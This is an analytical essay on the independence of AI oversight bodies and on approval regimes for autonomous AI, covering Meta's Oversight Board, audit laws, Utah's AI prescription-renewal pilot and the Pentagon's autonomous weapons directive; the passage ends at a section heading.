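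Yoshino and Lemos's conditions closely match the parts of independence. The company must obey some of the body's decisions and reply publicly to the rest. Funding must be irrevocable, so that the company can't punish a decision by cutting the budget. The body should control its own membership, and members should serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to apply standards that the company can't rewrite when they become inconvenient. The Board relies on international human rights law.

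By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions, which bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down, and more than 300 recommendations. Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is the Board's own count and treats full and partial adoption alike. Meta could reach a high adoption rate by accepting only the easiest parts of each proposal.

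A more serious weakness is that the Board's decisions bind Meta only on individual posts, while its proposals for changing the rules and systems that handle every other post are recommendations. A hospital panel with the same powers could order a radiologist to re-read one patient's scan but could only suggest a different threshold for the CT tool. For an autonomous system, binding power over rules and systems matters more than binding power over single cases, because most of the harm a panel can prevent lies in cases it will never see individually. Yoshino and Lemos call the Board "far from perfect", though as members they have an obvious interest in the success of this model of oversight. Their list of conditions still seems right, provided that the binding decisions cover the conditions of use.

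The same tests apply to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the AI company to its mission. Directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board, which gives it far more power than most oversight panels have. But the trust's governing agreement isn't public, trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have some power to override the trust. Outsiders therefore can't tell how it would fare in a serious conflict with investors.

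### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members and assesses evidence for governments. It doesn't approve systems, but it has "independent" in its name and published a preliminary report in mid-2026, so it is a good test case. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) examined what the panel had disclosed and found gaps in most of the parts.

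Member states appoint the panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist, but members serve in a personal capacity. The report lists its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but includes no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. The panel has to finish its reports in time for a diplomatic meeting whose schedule it doesn't control. Tucker and colleagues couldn't tell whether governments may edit the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the climate panel's Summary for Policymakers line by line.

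One gap in the panel's independence is its access to evidence. The panel warns in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this, though it may have had few other figures to use. A hospital panel is often in the same position when the vendor has run the only large study. It can at least record who produced each number and check some of the numbers on its own patients.

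The report also handles disagreement poorly, noting only that "no member endorses every point". Readers can't tell which points were contested, or whether the emphasis on catastrophic risk reflects a considered ranking or the research interests of prominent members.

Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They disclose at the end of the article that one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They ask the panel for roughly the same kind of disclosure.

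Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each member's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the public database for the UN panel. It also looks like the right default for a panel that approves medical AI, because patients and journalists may recognise a conflict that a committee of colleagues would let pass.

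### Company committees under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord. The text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* commits each company to four layers of checks. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

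Such a committee has two strengths. It can give management orders, which an outside panel usually can't, and it hears from both staff and auditors, so neither controls all of its evidence. It is weaker in how its members are appointed. Shareholders elect the directors, and Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds most of the votes at his company, so he can replace any director on the committee. The company also pays for every layer, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish what the committee finds.

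The signatories will also write the standards. They agreed to meet regularly to do so, and the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

The government has since set up an AI task force, which adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on several dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies were to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and would "aim" to have the board committees meet. The companies were therefore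 due to hire the auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check.

The accord itself sets no penalty for violations. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the FTC's chairman is also one of the task force's four leaders, according to Crowell & Moring. He would have to decide whether to pursue companies he is working with on federal AI policy.

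### Auditors whom the developer pays

Developers usually choose and pay their outside auditors, even though these auditors look more independent than a company committee. Laux warns that auditors may go easy on large AI firms to win repeat commissions.

An audit firm that depends on a developer for repeat business can have a strong financial reason to write clean reports, even if nobody behaves corruptly. Suppose the firm makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer, which renews the contract with 90% probability after a clean report and 50% after a critical one. If the firm always writes clean reports, it can expect 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 more years of work. If it writes one critical report now and clean ones afterwards, it can expect 0.5 × (1 + 9) = 5. The critical report therefore costs it $4 million in expected profit, before discounting. A single three-year contract that the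 developer can neither cancel nor renew would remove this loss, although other developers might still avoid a firm known for being strict.

Illinois was the first American state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement follows a year later and applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year.

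In Illinois, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. That presumably rules out owning the developer's shares, but it can't rule out being paid by the developer, because the developer hires the auditor. Illinois does better on publication than the White House accord, because a summary and a redacted report must come out within 30 days and also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

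The agenda is less independent, because the audit checks whether the developer has followed its own "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as the developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A developer with a vague framework can pass easily. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for a developer right at the threshold. Hospitals can't infer much from a clean audit either, since the Act concerns harms such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction and has little to do with missed bleeds.

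California has focused on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, with requirements for the organisations' expertise. In a release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor describes the framework as voluntary and under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A voluntary scheme mostly attracts developers who expect to pass, so buyers will learn more about developers who hold a certificate than about those who don't.

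Earlier drafts of SB 813 were more ambitious. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body had certified. That would have made certificates very valuable and given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Another draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, had a state commission write the standards and set procedures for suspending auditors. That would partly fix the incentive problem, because auditors who were too lenient would risk suspension.

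### The case for insiders and for secrecy

Strict independence has drawbacks, and some of the people who point them out have no panel seat to protect. An engineer who spent two years on the CT tool knows which scanner settings cause it to make errors. An outsider may need months to find this out, if the vendor allows it at all. The Cato Institute defends the White House accord partly on these grounds, arguing that companies can pick a specialised auditor who understands the technology without waiting for the government to run a licensing scheme.

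Conflict rules also shrink an already small pool. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law requires, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are qualified to audit advanced models, and 70 of them have worked for, invested in or taken grants from at least one large developer. A rule that bars anyone with such a tie leaves 30 people. If no more than 20 have ties to any one developer, a rule that bars people only from cases involving that developer leaves at least 80 for each case. The difference between the two rules is probably large in practice too, because people in this field change jobs often.

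A panel can still get insiders' knowledge without giving them a vote, by calling them as witnesses.

Secrecy has reasonable uses too. Patient records are confidential, a published test set soon stops being a good test, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Members may also speak more frankly if nobody will quote them. But these reasons justify withholding particular facts, and officials tend to withhold the whole document.

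In June 2026 Trump ordered a US government framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the framework, and that companies that weren't briefed might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the framework's release, arguing that Congress needs it while writing its own rules. Secrecy may well be justified for some of the tests, but it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from learning who conducts the reviews and what happens when a model fails.

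### Remedies

Recusal, in which a member with a conflict of interest sits out the case, is the least disruptive remedy and keeps most of the panel's members available. It works only if someone other than the member decides when it applies. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing conflict-of-interest committee to make that decision. Recusal can't deal with a tie to the whole industry, such as a career that depends on AI companies' research grants, so the panel also needs some members without such ties.

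A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a developer and judging its products. It should apply both before and after panel service, because a member who hopes to join the developer next year has as much reason to favor it as one who left last year, and a declaration of past jobs won't reveal that hope. Two years would be plausible for a panel on medical AI. After five, an engineer's knowledge of current systems may be too outdated to be much use. Long bans after service also put off good candidates unless the panel pays them properly.

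A panel's funding should not depend on its verdict. Tucker and colleagues propose pooled contributions for the UN panel, so that no single donor pays for a particular result. Auditors could be funded in a similar way, with developers paying into a common fund from which a regulator appoints and pays the auditor. The White House accord doesn't do this and, judging by the summaries, neither does the Illinois law. A common fund would remove most of the $4 million incentive in the example, but the regulator would need the skill to choose auditors well and some protection from political pressure.

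When the evidence is secret, a panel can include outside members with security clearance, who can read it and report whether the review was serious. But the ministry under review usually grants the clearance and may be able to withdraw it, which would in effect remove the member from the panel. Letting members appeal to a body outside the ministry would help, as would a rule allowing members who lose clearance to tell the legislature.

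Publishing dissents takes little effort. If two of nine members think the CT tool isn't ready to work alone, the hospital's staff should know that and why, because the dissent lists the failures they ought to watch for. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to set out competing views and the basis for each, and to publish how it reaches a conclusion when members disagree. A member who fears losing future work could dissent anonymously, but people may still be able to guess who it was on a panel of nine, so secure terms matter here as well.

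## How autonomous AI is approved in health care

Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions under an agreement that needed only three signatures. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, and Matt Pavelle, co-chief executive of Doctronic, signed on 23 October 2025. Mark Steinagel, who heads the state's licensing division, signed the next day. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published the agreement, including Doctronic's safety plan and drug list, so outsiders can follow this approval more closely than most.

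### What the state waived

The licensing division has promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed prescribing, but only while Doctronic keeps to the terms, and the promise doesn't give the software a licence. The division has also promised not to discipline doctors for relying on the AI if their only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and they have no contact with the patient.

This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which says that named professionals are responsible for what each tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". Fear of losing a licence normally makes doctors careful about what goes out under their name, but the agreement as signed weakens that fear.

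Patients can still sue, but at launch Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the price as $4 a renewal, so the cap would nearly always have been $200. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says its contracts forbid broad disclaimers and that companies must carry insurance or insure themselves.

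### The drug list

The signed list has 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic proposed the list, and several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists then reviewed it with the licensing division. They recommended removing some higher-risk drugs, and the state removed them before launch.

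The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests. In its May memorandum, the office proposed requiring blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, or blood thinners such as apixaban. If these drugs need routine tests, it isn't clear why they were on the list.

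The office has since removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. The memorandum also proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before it renews a blood thinner, and that patients taking one see a doctor after about 90 days. The office doesn't list either safeguard among the contract changes in its FAQ.

### How a renewal works

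A patient first proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah doctor takes over. Otherwise the AI asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to a doctor.

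The AI may not have access to the patient's full health record, so it can miss declining kidney function or a diagnosis the patient forgets to mention. The office acknowledged in its memorandum that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommended only that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and did not make either a requirement. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and requiring records or a visit would exclude many of them.

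### The evidence before launch

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company produced this figure itself, and both its founders are among the study's authors.

The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of visits and differed in only four. But the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in just 81% of visits, so it differed in about 95. In at least 91 of those, the treatment plans still counted as matching. Many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment whatever the exact diagnosis, which may explain this, but the standard for a match may also have been easy to meet.

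The study also tested urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care mostly involves diagnosing someone who has just fallen ill, while the main danger in renewing a long-term drug is that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

Even on the right task, agreement with doctors is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1,000 patients ask to renew a prescription, and the drug would now harm 10 of them. A program that approves every request agrees with a perfect doctor 99% of the time but misses all 10. A program that catches all 10 but also refuses 30 safe requests agrees only 97% of the time, so an official who looked only at the agreement rate would choose the first program.

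A doctor who works from the history the AI collected will miss whatever the patient left out, and if the doctor and the AI both approve the renewal, their shared mistake counts as agreement. Measuring safety requires tracking what happens to the patients afterwards and comparing them with similar patients who renewed their drugs in the usual way.

### From full review to sampling

Doctronic's agreement grants authorisation in stages. Utah has since approved systems that also diagnose, including one from Nolla Health that treats mild acne. The state describes stricter terms for these systems.

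| | Doctronic, as signed | Newer diagnosis-and-treatment pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage | A doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, for 250 patients | Two independent doctors check every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Second stage | Doctors check every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review cases weekly, after the event |
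| Third stage | Doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month | Reviewers audit at least 10% of cases each month |
| Score needed to leave the first stage | None stated | At least 95% agreement, and no case where the AI ignored a rule requiring it to stop |

Doctronic's agreement has a serious gap because it sets no pass mark for leaving the first stage. The company lists what it will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how quickly patients get their drugs, but not what results would keep the system in that stage. The office must approve the move to the second stage, so it can still refuse, but it has no published threshold to cite if it does.

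Accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. The agreement refers to patients. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported in January that doctors would check 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that the original rule was 250 prescriptions in total, and that it has changed this to 250 in each medication group. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may cover far fewer than 250 people.

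The change to groups is an improvement. The drug list has nine classes, and if those are the groups, doctors will check 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves the first stage. Under a single total of 250, most of the reviews could have been for renewals of allergy tablets and blood pressure pills, and blood thinners would have advanced largely because of those reviews. But the groups are still broad. Flecainide was in the same class as ordinary blood pressure pills, and even 250 reviews without an error can't rule out a rare, serious one.

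Accounts of the later stages also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10% of cases in the second stage and a random sample in the third. Under the agreement, however, doctors check every decision for 1,000 patients in the second stage. The signed terms should apply unless the office's director has amended them in writing.

### Results so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incident, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Where Doctronic's doctors and the AI disagreed, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

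The office published the first five months of results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and doctors thought 69% of those escalations were right and the rest too cautious. If these percentages cover all requests, doctors agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. This is well below 99.2%, though most people would rather have a system that is too cautious than one that isn't cautious enough.

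At least one doctor endorsed the renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it, according to another published figure. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. But reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the approval rate. A second doctor might not have approved some of the 91% that the first doctor approved. A fairer test would send a random sample of all cases to a second doctor who doesn't know what the AI or the first doctor decided.

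Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The State of Utah reports in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that it has started an independent evaluation. It also claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is encouraging, but agreement doesn't show that the AI is right.

Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This may well be sensible, because unnecessary refusals delay treatment. But the doctors would then have reviewed an earlier, more cautious version of the AI. The office should treat such tuning as a material change and restart the count for the affected drugs.

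Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first stage. Its initial term ran to October 2026. The office says in its FAQ that continuing after that requires a new decision, but doesn't say whether it has made one. The published results all come from the stage in which a doctor approved every renewal, so they can't show how safe the system is when it prescribes alone.

There is even less evidence of benefit. When it announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track safety, cost and whether patients took their drugs more reliably. Three months in, the office had only anecdotes about benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. It must report its findings to a committee of the Utah Legislature before 30 November each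 year.

### Who decided, and who was missing

Doctronic wrote the safety plan, proposed the drugs and employs the doctors who check the AI. The state consulted medical specialists, public health experts and regulators before the launch. It hasn't described any role for patients, human-factors specialists or safety engineers in that review. A human-factors specialist might have asked whether a doctor who has approved many sensible renewals in a row will still notice a dangerous one.

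The Utah Medical Licensing Board's absence is the strangest, because Doctronic, in its proposal, described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share the results with it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter asking for the pilot to be suspended. The board argued that each refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust the dose or notice a side effect, and that without a doctor's review patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

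*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum, pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up, where they may find an unrelated problem. It also criticised the thin evidence before launch and the lack of plans for independent evaluation. The head of the American Medical Association warned of serious risks if AI renews prescriptions without a doctor's input. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the board's call for suspension.

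In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce denied any interest in a company's finances and complained that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. It also wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since stopping the first stage would have protected few patients. But it barely addresses the main objection, which concerns the later stage, when doctors no longer check each renewal first.

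The office made a better case in its May memorandum. It argued that the AI should be compared with how doctors and pharmacists actually handle refills, which is often less careful than the board's letter suggests. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Running out of drugs also harms patients. The memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking their medication, though faster renewals could prevent only some of these. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, including being unable to afford them.

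The office concedes that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist can see the patient and may know them. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic could renew the same drug repeatedly, up to a limit for each drug, before the patient had to see a clinician.

The board had no vote on the decision, which went against it, but it and the other critics got much of what they wanted. The state and the board now have a joint working group that reviews new proposals before approval, and the state plans to send future proposals to outside evaluators too. It has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. The state has also set up an advisory group. Its partial list of members names 12 people, including doctors, a pharmacy professor, a health-law professor and a partner at an investment firm, but nobody described as a patient representative.

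### What the device regulator decides and what the hospital decides

In most countries, a national regulator decides whether a company may sell a medical device and for what purpose, but not whether a particular hospital should buy it or who should answer its alarms at night. The table compares the hospital's CT tool with Doctronic's system.

| Decision | CT tool in a hospital | Doctronic in Utah |
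| --- | --- | --- |
| May the company offer it for this purpose? | The device regulator decides | The state waived its own rules, and the federal regulator has stayed out |
| Which patients may it handle? | The regulator sets the intended use, and the hospital can narrow it | The state agreed the limits with the company |
| Who checks its work? | The hospital's radiologists | Doctors whom Doctronic employs |
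| Who can stop it? | The hospital at its own site, the regulator everywhere | The state office or the company |

A hospital that distrusts the CT tool can refuse it even after the regulator has approved it. American doctors may also use an authorised device for purposes outside its label, so the hospital's committee is often the only body that can stop a tool's use from gradually spreading to patients nobody tested it on. Utah's pilot lacks this second check because Doctronic both develops and deploys the system, so it has no customer with its own safety staff. Pharmacists come closest to providing that check, but they see one prescription at a time and don't know the system's error rate.

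The FDA could provide some of the missing scrutiny, but it has chosen not to. In January it declined to comment on the pilot and told Politico that the matter was outside its remit. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, said it might keep deferring to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation. Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force, so it can't protect the company from such a requirement.

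The system may fall under federal device law. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the reasons for its advice, but a system that sends a renewal straight to the pharmacy has no professional to advise. The best argument against applying device law is probably that renewing a prescription is the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Boyd admitted the confusion, saying of such systems that "maybe you could call them devices".

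Generative systems that only advise a clinician face less federal scrutiny since the FDA issued new guidance in January 2026. The STAT opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned that many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. If so, hospital committees will have to do vetting that they could previously leave to the agency, and many don't have the staff for it.

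No public body has certified that Doctronic's system is safe enough to prescribe alone. The federal regulator regards the system as a matter for the state, and the state says it is only running a test.

### Britain's attempt to join the two halves

According to the MHRA, Britain's National Commission examined AI devices together with accountability, clinical practice and how health organisations govern AI. It gathered evidence from public workshops, expert working groups and sessions with groups that officials seldom hear from. The Commission concluded that regulation has to evolve alongside the technology.

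The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, but they are not yet in force. Until ministers and the MHRA turn them into law and guidance, a British hospital that wants to use an autonomous system must follow the existing device rules.

Junior doctors earn harder cases through their own work, but the commissioners' idea of "earned autonomy" would give an AI system more freedom because its developer has a good record. Ten years of reliable imaging tools may be useful evidence that a company is well run, but that record is little evidence of whether its first prescribing agent will detect a dangerous drug interaction. It would be safer to have each system earn autonomy separately for each task, and to use the company's record mainly to decide how closely to check its paperwork.

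### Licensing an AI like a doctor

Utah is considering "physician licensure" for AI, one of four long-term options listed in its slides for the medical board. The AI would be trained and evaluated by the FDA, then complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring. After that, the licensing division could act against it as it does against doctors. The other options are AI working under a doctor's supervision, evidence from structured clinical trials, and oversight throughout the model's life.

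Current law doesn't fit the plan well. Most state laws assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a summary by the law firm Quarles, and some states have passed laws to keep it that way. The plan also relies on the FDA to evaluate the system before its residency, which the agency has so far declined to do for Doctronic.

The comparison is still useful for designing an approval. After passing her exams, a new doctor works under supervision. Her supervisors check everything at first, then the harder cases, and let her do more as they see what she can do. Medicine also limits what each professional may do, so even an excellent podiatrist shouldn't treat pneumonia. Drug lists and approved conditions of use limit software in the same way. This is a good approach because nobody has to decide whether an AI is competent in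 general.

The comparison with doctors is weaker for exams. A medical exam samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and this works reasonably well because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how a blood thinner works will almost certainly realise that a patient who reports black stools may be bleeding. AI abilities are more uneven, so a system might answer the exam question correctly but miss this warning sign when a patient describes it in slang. An AI therefore needs testing on far more of the situations it will handle. Such testing is much easier than it would be with a doctor, because a panel can run the system on 10,000 old cases overnight.

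Updates are a bigger problem because one update changes every copy of the software at once, while a doctor changes slowly and her bad habits affect only her own patients. Suppose an AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a day, and an update on Friday evening makes it stop asking about bleeding. By Monday evening it has processed 6,000 renewals without the question. If 5% of them are for blood thinners, 300 patients have missed the check, a number that a doctor who forgot the same question would take months to reach.

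A licence for an AI should cover a particular version. An update that could affect clinical decisions should have to pass the earlier test cases again and then return to full review for a time. Cosmetic changes, such as a new button colour, should be exempt. Regulators can also agree in advance which changes a developer may make and how it must test them, through what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan.

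Discipline doesn't work as well for AI as it does for doctors either. The threat of suspension deters doctors partly because they have a career to lose. An AI has nothing comparable to lose, so any deterrent has to target the company and the doctors who let the AI use their names. Utah has promised some of those doctors that it won't discipline them.

When a state suspends a doctor, her colleagues can usually take over her patients, but suspending an AI also cuts off every patient who relies on it on the same day, including people who turned to it because they had no doctor. Before Utah lets Doctronic prescribe alone, it should ask who would handle renewals during a suspension and whether there are enough of those people. Otherwise officials may hesitate to switch off a faulty system because too many patients depend on it.

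## How autonomous weapons are approved

An American autonomous weapon generally needs six signatures, three before formal development and three more before troops receive it. Utah's prescribing pilot needed three in total. The weapons procedure is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, describes the 2023 text as its first major update.

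Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank targets and choose when to fire. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type, such as every tank of a given model.

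The table applies the rules to some invented weapons.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that hits the one truck an operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that searches a valley and hits any tank of one model | Yes | A model of tank is a type of target, not a specific group |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones swarming a staffed base | No | Exemption for local defence against equipment |
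| The same gun, set to fire at people climbing the fence | Yes | The exemption doesn't cover attacks on people |
| Jammer that disables drones by itself | No | Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Malware that chooses which computers to attack | No | The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Probably not | The directive covers only weapon systems |

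Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The defensive exemptions make sense because nobody can approve each shot against a salvo of missiles. But such weapons aren't necessarily safe. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The military service that wants the weapon normally decides whether an exemption applies. It has to document the decision before development and again before fielding, but the directive doesn't assign any office to check it routinely. The decision can also depend on how the service intends to use the weapon, which counts as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some fielded weapons are technically able to act autonomously and are semi-autonomous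 only because of policy. An instruction to the crew may be the only thing that exempts those weapons from the senior review.

### What the officials must find

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, joins them before fielding. All three officials in each review have to approve the weapon.

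| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Tests and training have demonstrated this |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate finding |
| People and objects that aren't targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate finding |
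| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes in use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate finding | They have adequate training, an understandable interface and clear steps for switching functions off |
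| AI ethics principles | Plans exist for following them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Officials make a separate finding on the risk to bystanders only in the earlier review, when the weapon may still be mostly a design. The later review covers that risk indirectly, because the tests have to consider the consequences of unintended attacks, including unacceptable collateral damage. But the risk to civilians seems important enough for officials to make a separate finding again once they have test results.

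The list also contains no numbers. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and leaves the research under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Officials could set a threshold for each weapon before testing begins. A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, since a stray shot at sea usually does less harm than one in a city. Without a threshold, officials who refuse to approve a weapon have no set standard to cite, like Utah's AI office.

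### The working group

Senior officials can't examine test data themselves, so the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group prepares the file. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair and sends representatives. The other members represent:

- the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment
- the under secretary for research and engineering
- the department's general counsel
- the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer
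- the director of operational test and evaluation
- the Joint Staff directorates for strategy (J5), communications and cyber (J6), and force structure and resources (J8)
- the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs

The group helps the three officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests" but has no vote on the weapon. If a service asks, it also advises whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up in that review. Breaking Defense described it as a central clearinghouse, which is useful to a programme manager who would otherwise have to work out which offices to satisfy.

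The panel includes lawyers and testers, so someone should notice an unlawful design or a weak trial. No member is specifically assigned to represent civilians near the target or the troops who will operate the weapon. Members may raise these groups' concerns anyway, but some, such as the budget directorate's representative, have other priorities.

### Human judgment over the use of force

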